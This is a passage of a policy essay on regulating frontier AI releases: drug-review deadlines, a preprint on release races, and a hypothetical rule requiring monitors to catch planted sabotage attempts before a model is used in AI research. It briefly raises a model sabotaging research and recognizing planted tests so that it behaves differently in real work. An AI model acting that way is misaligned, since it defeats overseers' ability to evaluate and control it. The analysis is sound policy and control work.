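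A drug-review deadline also sets a maximum time for the regulator, whereas a waiting period sets a minimum time for the developer. A regulator close to its deadline has to hurry. Nobody has to approve anything by the end of a waiting period, so reviewers have no similar reason to hurry, though a company may treat the end of the wait as proof that its model is safe.

The drug evidence therefore bears more on the NSA reviews in the American AI Security Act. A developer could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline, so reviewers with doubts would be under pressure to finish in time. The FDA faces less of this pressure, because a drug doesn't go on sale automatically when a deadline passes.

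### A model of competing releases

*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, models competition between AI developers. Each firm's system improves the longer the firm works on it, but the first to release gains an advantage, so each firm has a reason to release before its rival. If a firm releases too early, the rest of society bears part of the harm.

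The preprint finds that in equilibrium, when no firm can do better by changing only its own release date, firms release earlier than would be best for society. Waiting would reduce the harm to others, but the firm that waited would lose first place.

The preprint compares four ways to correct this:

| Intervention | Result in the model |
|---|---|
| Minimum quality standard | Can produce the best outcome for society |
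| Mandatory release delay | Lowers the quality of released models |
| Voluntary safety commitment | Can keep firms cooperating if others can observe it and believe it |
| Tax on the harm to others | Helps, but doesn't remove the race to be first |

A mandatory delay can make models arrive both later and worse. Suppose two firms would each release a model after 100 days of development, but a law makes them wait 30 days between announcing a finished model and releasing it. They now race to announce first. If both announce after 85 days, the public gets their models on day 115, which is 15 days later than without the law, and with 15 fewer days of work in them.

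This happens because a model's quality is fixed at the announcement. If firms could keep improving their models during the wait, they would have less reason to finish badly. But evaluators would then test different versions from the ones the public gets. A rule could let firms repair faults that evaluators find and require new tests of the repaired version.

The preprint's favorable result for quality standards should not count for much in choosing between dates and conditions. A regulator can enforce a standard only if it can measure quality, and Lifland objects that nobody can yet measure risk, the relevant part of quality, well enough.

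### A minimum wait and a condition together

A rule could combine the two so that neither has to do all the work. This hypothetical version covers the use of a new frontier model in AI research:

1. The developer files a fingerprint of the finished model with an outside evaluator. For at least 30 days, it may use the model only for testing and safety work.
2. The evaluator plants attempts at sabotage among the model's actions. The developer's monitors must catch more than 95% of them, and the whole 95% confidence interval must lie above that level.
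3. If the developer changes the model, the new version must wait at least 14 days, but the 30 days don't start again.
4. The evaluator publishes the result. Until the model passes, it stays out of research.

The earliest day of use is the latest of three dates:

first day of use = max(30, day of last change + 14, day the condition is met)

Suppose a model goes through the process like this:

| Day | What happens |
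|---|---|
| 0 | The developer files the fingerprint |
| 12 | The monitors catch 172 of 200 planted attempts, or 86%, so the model fails |
| 22 | The developer files a repaired version that the monitors can follow more easily |
| 30 | The monitors catch 194 of 200, or 97%, but the interval runs from 93.6% to 98.6% |
| 34 | In a larger test, they catch 970 of 1,000, and the interval runs from 95.8% to 97.9% |
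| 36 | The repaired version completes its 14 days |

The condition is met on day 34, but the repaired version has to wait until day 36, so

first day of use = max(30, 22 + 14, 34) = 36

With a 30-day wait and no condition, the developer could have started using the original version on day 30, with monitors that missed one attempt in seven. With the condition alone, it could have started using the repaired version on day 34.

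The minimum wait would burden a developer more if its model clearly passed on day 12, because the developer would have to wait another 18 days. Testers could use that time to look for faults that the planted attempts don't cover, though it may still be too short for faults that take months to find.

Choosing the 95% level would still require judgment, but an agency could set it once, for every company, before any particular model was waiting for approval. Even with this rule, a model could recognize the planted attempts and behave differently in real work. The evaluator would therefore have to keep changing the attempts and compare the results with what monitors find in the permitted safety work.

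A slow evaluator could also hold up a company indefinitely. A court could order the evaluator to finish its tests, but a rule that granted automatic approval after a missed deadline would recreate the pressure to hurry that Carpenter and colleagues suspected at the FDA.

As models improve, the agency would also have to review the 30 days and the 95% level, at least every six months.
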